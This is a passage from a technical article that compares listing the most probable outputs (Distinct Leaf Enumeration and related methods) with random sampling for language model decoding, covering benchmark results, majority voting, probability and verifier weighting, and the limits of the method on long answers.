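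| All outputs above 9% | 76.0% | 9.3 | 9 h 32 min | 71.6% |
| All outputs above 0.5% | 83.5% | 84.7 | 80 h 56 min | 71.8% |

Listing outputs with a probability above 9% took a quarter of the time of random sampling. It also solved 0.8 percentage points more puzzles, which is only about three of the 400. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% produced many more correct candidates but hardly raised the final score, because the model also had many more wrong ones to reject.

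A fixed threshold works here because the model writes only the finished grid. At most 11 outputs can have a probability above 9%, and if the model wrote worked solutions hundreds of tokens long, even one output would rarely be that probable.

### Distinct Leaf Enumeration on small and larger models

Distinct Leaf Enumeration ranks outputs and sets no threshold for complete texts, but it does truncate the choice of tokens at each step. *ε-Leaf Enumeration*, which describes nearly the same method, explains that there would otherwise be too many continuations to list. The main tests used ε-sampling, which removes every token whose probability is no higher than ε and rescales the rest. At ε = 0.05, at most 19 tokens can survive at any step, and the method cannot branch where only one does.

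Li and colleagues first tested Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, with eight outputs per problem. They scored GSM8K and MMLU-Pro by majority vote and counted a HumanEval problem as solved if any of the eight programs worked.

| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 31.61% | 33.54% | 16.24% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.6 | 41.32% | 48.17% | 17.84% |
| ε-sampling | 40.94% | 47.56% | 17.20% |
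| Beam search | 36.92% | 32.93% | 15.01% |
| Distinct Leaf Enumeration | 44.05% | 52.44% | 17.97% |

The gains over ε-sampling were 3.1 points on GSM8K and 4.9 on HumanEval. Over a stronger baseline, sampling at a temperature of 0.6, the gains were 2.7 points on GSM8K and 4.3 on HumanEval, or seven of its 164 problems. On MMLU-Pro, the lead over this baseline was only 0.1 points. The results table includes no temperature below 0.6, which might have narrowed the gap further.

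Listing and sampling followed roughly the same curve of accuracy against coverage, with listing further along it for the same number of outputs.

Some of the gain comes from greedy decoding. With two outputs, Distinct Leaf Enumeration scored 34.57% on GSM8K, compared with 26.84% for ε-sampling. A variant that always branched at the latest possible point scored 33.81% with two outputs and 34.12% with eight. Its answers presumably almost all agreed with the greedy one, so a single greedy answer probably scores about 34%. Most of Distinct Leaf Enumeration's lead at two outputs therefore comes from greedy decoding, and its rise from 34.57% to 44.05% comes from the branches.

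The researchers compared five ways of choosing where to branch, again with eight outputs:

| Next branch | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable opening (standard method) | 44.05% | 52.44% |
| Earliest position | 44.35% | 51.22% |
| Random, weighted by the opening's probability | 44.43% | 53.05% |
| Most probable alternative token | 35.25% | 40.24% |
| Latest position | 34.12% | 31.71% |

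The fourth rule is effectively the one Priority Sampling uses, and it did far worse here than the standard method. Many near-ties in a worked solution are probably between two wordings of the same thing, so this rule would use up its outputs on rephrasings.

Choosing branches at random worked as well as choosing them deterministically, so the benefit seems to come from avoiding repeats and finishing greedily rather than from removing randomness.

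Larger models gained less. In each cell below, the first figure is for ε-sampling and the second for Distinct Leaf Enumeration.

| Model | GSM8K, 2 outputs | GSM8K, 8 outputs | HumanEval, 2 outputs | HumanEval, 8 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 26.8 → 34.6 | 40.9 → 44.1 | 32.9 → 38.4 | 47.6 → 52.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.8 → 33.2 | 40.0 → 38.1 | 37.8 → 41.5 | 54.9 → 59.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.4 → 64.4 | 69.1 → 71.7 | 55.5 → 59.2 | 75.6 → 78.7 |
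| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.4 → 84.2 | 89.9 → 88.9 | 72.6 → 79.9 | 88.4 → 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 89.2 → 90.1 | 92.7 → 92.2 | 73.2 → 76.8 | 88.4 → 89.0 |

With two outputs, listing did better than sampling for every model. With eight, it did worse on GSM8K for three of the five models, and its lead on HumanEval with the 14B model was a single problem. Its lead on GSM8K with the 3B model also depends on which sampling method it is compared with, since min-p sampling scored 73.7% with eight outputs.

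### Tokens and running time

Independent samples often start the same way, and the model generates the shared opening again for each one, whereas Distinct Leaf Enumeration generates it only once. In code sampled from the 0.5B model, 11 to 17% of tokens repeated the opening of an earlier answer, and this share rose with the number of answers.

The largest reported reduction in generated tokens is on GSM8K with a budget of 32 outputs. To reach about 34% accuracy, sampling generated more than 150 tokens per output, while Distinct Leaf Enumeration needed fewer than 20. But the sampling figure is for ε = 0.45, where at most two tokens can remain at any step. At such high values of ε, the list often ran out of branches before reaching 32 outputs, which lowers its average. A single greedy answer also seems to reach about 34% accuracy.

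Comparing the methods at a fixed token budget is fairer. At ε = 0.3, Distinct Leaf Enumeration completed more answers than sampling with the same number of tokens and was more accurate, especially when the budget was small.

It also ran faster than sampling on SGLang, which reuses stored computation for openings it has already processed. The advantage was greatest at high values of ε and when the engine handled only one or two requests at a time. With larger batches, the hardware can generate many independent samples at once, while a listing method has to compute one answer's alternatives before it can rank them. Grubisic and colleagues describe the same limitation in Priority Sampling and suggest that idle processors could each take the next alternative from the queue.

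### What a vote among distinct outputs means

When texts are sampled independently, the share that give a particular answer estimates the total probability of all texts that lead to it. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses these shares to measure how consistent a model's answers are. A list of distinct outputs counts each text once regardless of its probability, so the shares no longer estimate the probability of each answer.

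Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to one text with the right answer and 0.1 to each of three texts that share a wrong answer. A majority vote over random samples will usually pick the right answer, and more reliably as the number of samples grows. If the four texts are listed instead and each is counted once, the wrong answer wins by three votes to one.

Helcig and Jaggi describe the aim as finding more correct answers while keeping enough evidence for the vote to select them. Listing helps find correct answers but can weaken the evidence for the vote. This may be why its lead disappeared more often on GSM8K, where a vote chose the answer, than on HumanEval, where one correct program is enough.

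The obvious remedy is to weight each vote by the text's probability, which would give 0.6 to the right answer in the example and 0.3 to the wrong one. When Li and colleagues tried this on GSM8K, the 0.5B model's score fell from 44.05% to 41.77% and the 7B model's rose from 88.86% to 89.16%. They found no consistent benefit and recommend equal votes.

Weighting long texts by their probability is unreliable because the probability depends heavily on wording. If one solution contains ten more 50/50 choices between synonyms than another, its weight is 1,024 times smaller, although its reasoning may be just as good. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) argue in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* that, for reasoning, it matters whether many plausible paths support an answer, not how likely any single text is.

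Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, estimated how far to trust a model's answer by comparing it with ten alternatives, which they listed with beam search and weighted by probability. On question-answering tests, this predicted answer quality better than using randomly sampled alternatives for all six models. The advantage was clearest for very short answers, where 30 to 50% of random samples were duplicates, and became negligible once answers reached about seven tokens.

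The paper also claims that a weighted list of M outputs is sure to have a lower expected squared error than M random samples if its coverage m exceeds 1 − 1/(2√M), which is 0.842 for ten outputs. The proof is wrong, because it relies on the largest error that random samples could have, when it needs the smallest. If every listed output agrees with the answer and every unlisted one disagrees, a list with a coverage of 0.85 is off by 0.15, while ten random samples have a typical error of 0.11. The same formulas do guarantee an advantage if

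m > M / (M + 1)

or 0.909 for ten outputs. The paper reports that 22.7% of questions in one test met its lower threshold, so the share with a real guarantee can't be higher than that.

Another option is to weight votes with a verifier, a second network trained to judge whether each step of a solution is correct. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested this. Three of its four authors had also worked on Distinct Leaf Enumeration. The table shows average accuracy over five tests of mathematics, science, common sense and logic, with 25 outputs per problem.

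| Model | Accuracy, sampled | Accuracy, listed | Tokens, sampled | Tokens, listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 59.4% | 60.6% | 14,791 | 14,655 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.3% | 59.2% | 15,260 | 14,953 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.2% | 67.9% | 21,573 | 13,285 |

Listing scored higher than sampling on two models and lower on the third, where it used 38% fewer tokens. The random samples were drawn at temperature 1, whereas the listed outputs excluded unlikely tokens and were completed greedily, so the comparison again mixes the effect of listing with that of sharpening. The Qwen result also depends on how the verifier's step scores are combined. The figures in the table come from multiplying all the step scores, but using only the lowest one puts sampling ahead, at 61.1% to 59.9%.

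The paper's own method samples each step at random and uses the verifier to decide whether to keep it. On the Qwen model it reached 63.1% with 15,179 tokens, so random sampling with the verifier checking each step did better than listing outputs and applying the verifier at the end.

### Different wording, same answer

Distinct Leaf Enumeration uses early stopping to avoid listing rewordings of the same answer. If the ten tokens after a new choice match those that followed a different choice at the same point in an earlier answer, the program drops the branch and explores another. It would usually drop a branch that replaces "So" with "Thus". But the rule compares tokens position by position, so it can miss a branch that adds a comma after "Thus", because the comma shifts the later tokens by one position.

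With eight outputs, the rule stopped 8.9% of branches. When Li and colleagues let those branches continue, only 17% ended in exactly the same text as an earlier answer, but 86% reached the same final answer. They conclude that early stopping mostly removes redundant answers. But they don't report how often the other branches agreed with earlier answers, so it is hard to tell whether 86% is high.

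Removing branches that agree may also be unsuitable for voting, since self-consistency relies on separate solutions reaching the same answer. Early stopping had a small effect on accuracy. It raised the standard method's GSM8K score from 43.29% to 44.05%, but lowered the earliest-position rule's score from 45.11% to 44.35%.

A list without duplicates can be less varied than a random sample. For ε below 0.3, random ε-sampling produced a larger share of distinct ten-token runs than Distinct Leaf Enumeration, probably because greedy endings tend to use similar phrases. The researchers argue that this share measures only surface variation, and that their method was still more accurate.

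### Long answers

Long texts offer far more branch points than any budget can explore. Suppose an answer contains 50 choices, each between a token with a probability of 0.7 and one with 0.3, whatever came before. The best alternatives to the greedy answer have openings with these probabilities:

0.3, 0.21, 0.147, 0.103, 0.09, 0.072, 0.063

Together with the greedy answer, these make eight outputs. Non-greedy choices occur only in the first five of the 50 positions. If those early choices concern how to phrase the introduction, the eight outputs may introduce the same method in different words.

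Avoiding duplicates also stops being useful, because two random samples would be identical only about once in 700 billion pairs. The greedy answer has a probability of 0.7⁵⁰, or about 1 in 56 million, so even the eight most probable texts together cover almost none of the total probability.

Li and colleagues answer part of this objection by pointing out that models trained to follow instructions are often very confident, so few tokens survive truncation, leaving fewer places to branch. But they tested the method on short problems and did not test models trained to write long reasoning. They recommend it for tightly constrained tasks, small budgets and inference engines that reuse openings, and accept that coverage is a poor guide when the correct answer is improbable. For future work, they suggest listing the most probable outputs and sampling from the rest.
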